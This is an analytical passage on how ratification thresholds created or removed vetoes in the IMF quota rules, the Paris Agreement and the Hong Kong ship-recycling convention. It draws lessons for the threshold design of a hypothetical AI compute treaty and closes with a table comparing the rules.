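In the IMF's original table of quotas, the United States had $2,750 million out of $8,800 million, or 31.25 percent. The threshold was 65 percent, so a veto required more than 35 percent, and the United States did not have one. If it had refused to join, the remaining states' quotas would have been only 3.75 points above the threshold, and Britain, the Soviet Union, China, France and India would each have been pivotal.

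The Soviet Union, with 13.6 percent, stayed out. That made the United States pivotal, because the remaining countries had only 55.1 percent. The threshold alone gave no state a veto, but one large state's refusal was enough to create one. The veto had no effect, since the United States deposited its acceptance on 20 December 1945, a week before the agreement took effect.

The American share of the votes has since fallen by about half, but the United States still has a veto because members raised the threshold for changing quotas. The 1944 text required four-fifths of the votes. A later version of the Fund's articles, reproduced in Parliament of Guyana's *Order No. 42 of 1969* (1969), required 85 percent for changes that follow a general review. The current text, summarised in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, requires 85 percent for any change in quotas,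 so a member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block one. The United States had 16.49 percent in April 2025, according to the IMF's *Annual Report 2025 Appendices* (2025), which would not have been enough for a veto under the four-fifths rule.

Twice since 2010, the US Congress has delayed a change to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that most members had accepted. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to increase its resources and give more weight to countries such as China and Brazil. Key parts of the package needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, so they could not take effect without American approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains. Congress approved the package only after more than five years, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. By January 2016, 149 members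 with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the reform of the IMF's board, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the American 16.74 percent, the other 148 would have had 77.3 percent, less than the 85 percent required.

The second delay concerns a 50 percent increase in all quotas, which the governors approved in December 2023. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The increase needed another 12.22 percentage points. The United States has about 17 percent of the quotas, and the other members that had yet to consent had only about 10 percent between them. In May 2026 the Fund extended the deadline again, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase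 Quotas* (2026).

Lawder and Shalal report that Congress left the increase out of a spending bill in March 2026, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his predecessor, Janet Yellen, both supported it. Some Republicans thought it would favour China in the long run. An American administration that wanted an AI treaty could have the same trouble with Congress.

Most of the countries that lend directly to the Fund agreed to keep those loans available until the quota increase takes effect. By October 2025, 36 lenders had completed the extension, and the United States was not among them. Like provisional application, the loans do part of what the blocked change was meant to do, without needing the consent of the state that is blocking it.

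### The Paris Agreement: low concentration makes the difference

The Paris climate agreement required ratification by 55 parties that accounted for 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In the UNFCCC's table, China accounts for 20.09 percent, the United States for 17.89, the European Union's members together for 12.08 and Russia for 7.53. No state comes close to the 45 percent needed for a veto.

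If the United States had refused, the slack would have been about 27 points, more than any other party's share. If China had refused as well, the slack would have fallen to 7.02 points, and both the European Union as a bloc and Russia would have been pivotal, with Russia's share exceeding the slack by only half a point. The United States and China joined together in September 2016, and Russia's wait until 2019 did not delay entry into force. UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016) reports that states had met both conditions by 5 October 2016, less than ten months after adopting the agreement.

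The Paris Agreement's two thresholds, if used in a compute treaty, would give the United States a veto with 27 percentage points to spare. Emissions are spread more evenly than compute, so the Paris Agreement could set a threshold above half without giving any single state a veto. Its obligations were also fairly undemanding, since each country set its own target, so its quick ratification is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a strict limit on AI.

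The Paris table would be a poor model for measuring compute. It uses each party's latest reported emissions, so China's figure is for 2005, Russia's is for 2013 and a few date from 1990. This is tolerable because emissions change slowly. World compute grows so fast that a state whose compute grew at the same rate, but whose figures were a year old, would receive less than a third of its proper weight.

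### Shipping: two weights and two decisive states

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, administers it. According to the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), the convention needed 15 states with at least 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage to enter into force. Those states' yards also had to be able to recycle the equivalent of at least 3 percent of their combined fleets.

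Liberia and Bangladesh met the last conditions when they ratified on the same day in June 2023. Liberia brought the tonnage above 40 percent, and Bangladesh supplied the missing recycling capacity, as Seatrade Maritime also reported. The 22 parties then had 45.81 percent of world tonnage. Neither country is a major economy. Liberia mattered because foreign shipowners register their vessels there, and Bangladesh because it has many of the recycling yards.

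An AI treaty that counted compute by location could give a large weight to a country that hosts data centres for American companies, just as shipping treaties that count tonnage by flag give a large weight to Liberia, where many foreign-owned ships are registered. A second condition could still be useful if the treaty tracked new chips. Basing it on the capacity to make chips or chip-making machines would give weight to Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose participation matters more than their compute shares suggest.

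The convention's third condition measures recycling capacity against the combined fleet of the states that have ratified, so each new flag state raises the requirement. Drafters should avoid this awkward feature. The IMO's figures imply that the parties had a combined fleet of about 720 million gross tons in 2023 and recycling capacity equal to 3.31 percent of it. If a country with another 75 million tons and no recycling yards had also ratified by then, the proportion would have been below the required 3 percent, and its ratification would have delayed entry into force.

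Removing a veto lets willing states go ahead, but it does not make states more likely to want to join. No state had a veto over the Hong Kong Convention's tonnage condition, because blocking it would have taken more than 60 percent of the world's fleet. The convention still took 14 years to meet its conditions and another two to take effect, in June 2025. By then it had 24 parties with 57.15 percent of world tonnage, according to the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*.

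### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the eight-holder example without a head-count condition. The last column gives the smallest share of world compute at which the treaty, or the named stage, could take effect.

| Rule | Veto holders | Pivotal states after a US refusal | Minimum compute covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 or 67 percent | United States | None, since the treaty cannot start | 72% |
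| Threshold of 80 percent | United States | None, since the treaty cannot start | 81% |
| Threshold of 25 percent | None | China | 25% |
| Threshold of 18 percent | None | None | 18% |
| Weights capped at 25, half of the capped total | None | All seven others | 28% |
| Weights capped at 9, half of the capped total | None | None | 18% |
| US compute left out, 67 percent of the rest | China | China | 19% |
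| US compute left out, 50 percent of the rest | None | None | 15% |
| 67 percent, then 18 percent after a deadline | United States until the deadline, then none | None after the deadline | 72% before the deadline, 18% after |
| Ratifiers may start among themselves | None | None | No minimum (6% with two small holders) |
| Reporting at 18 percent, training cap at 67 percent | None for reporting, United States for the cap | None for reporting; the cap cannot start | 18% for reporting, 72% for the cap |
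| Provisional application | None | None | No minimum |
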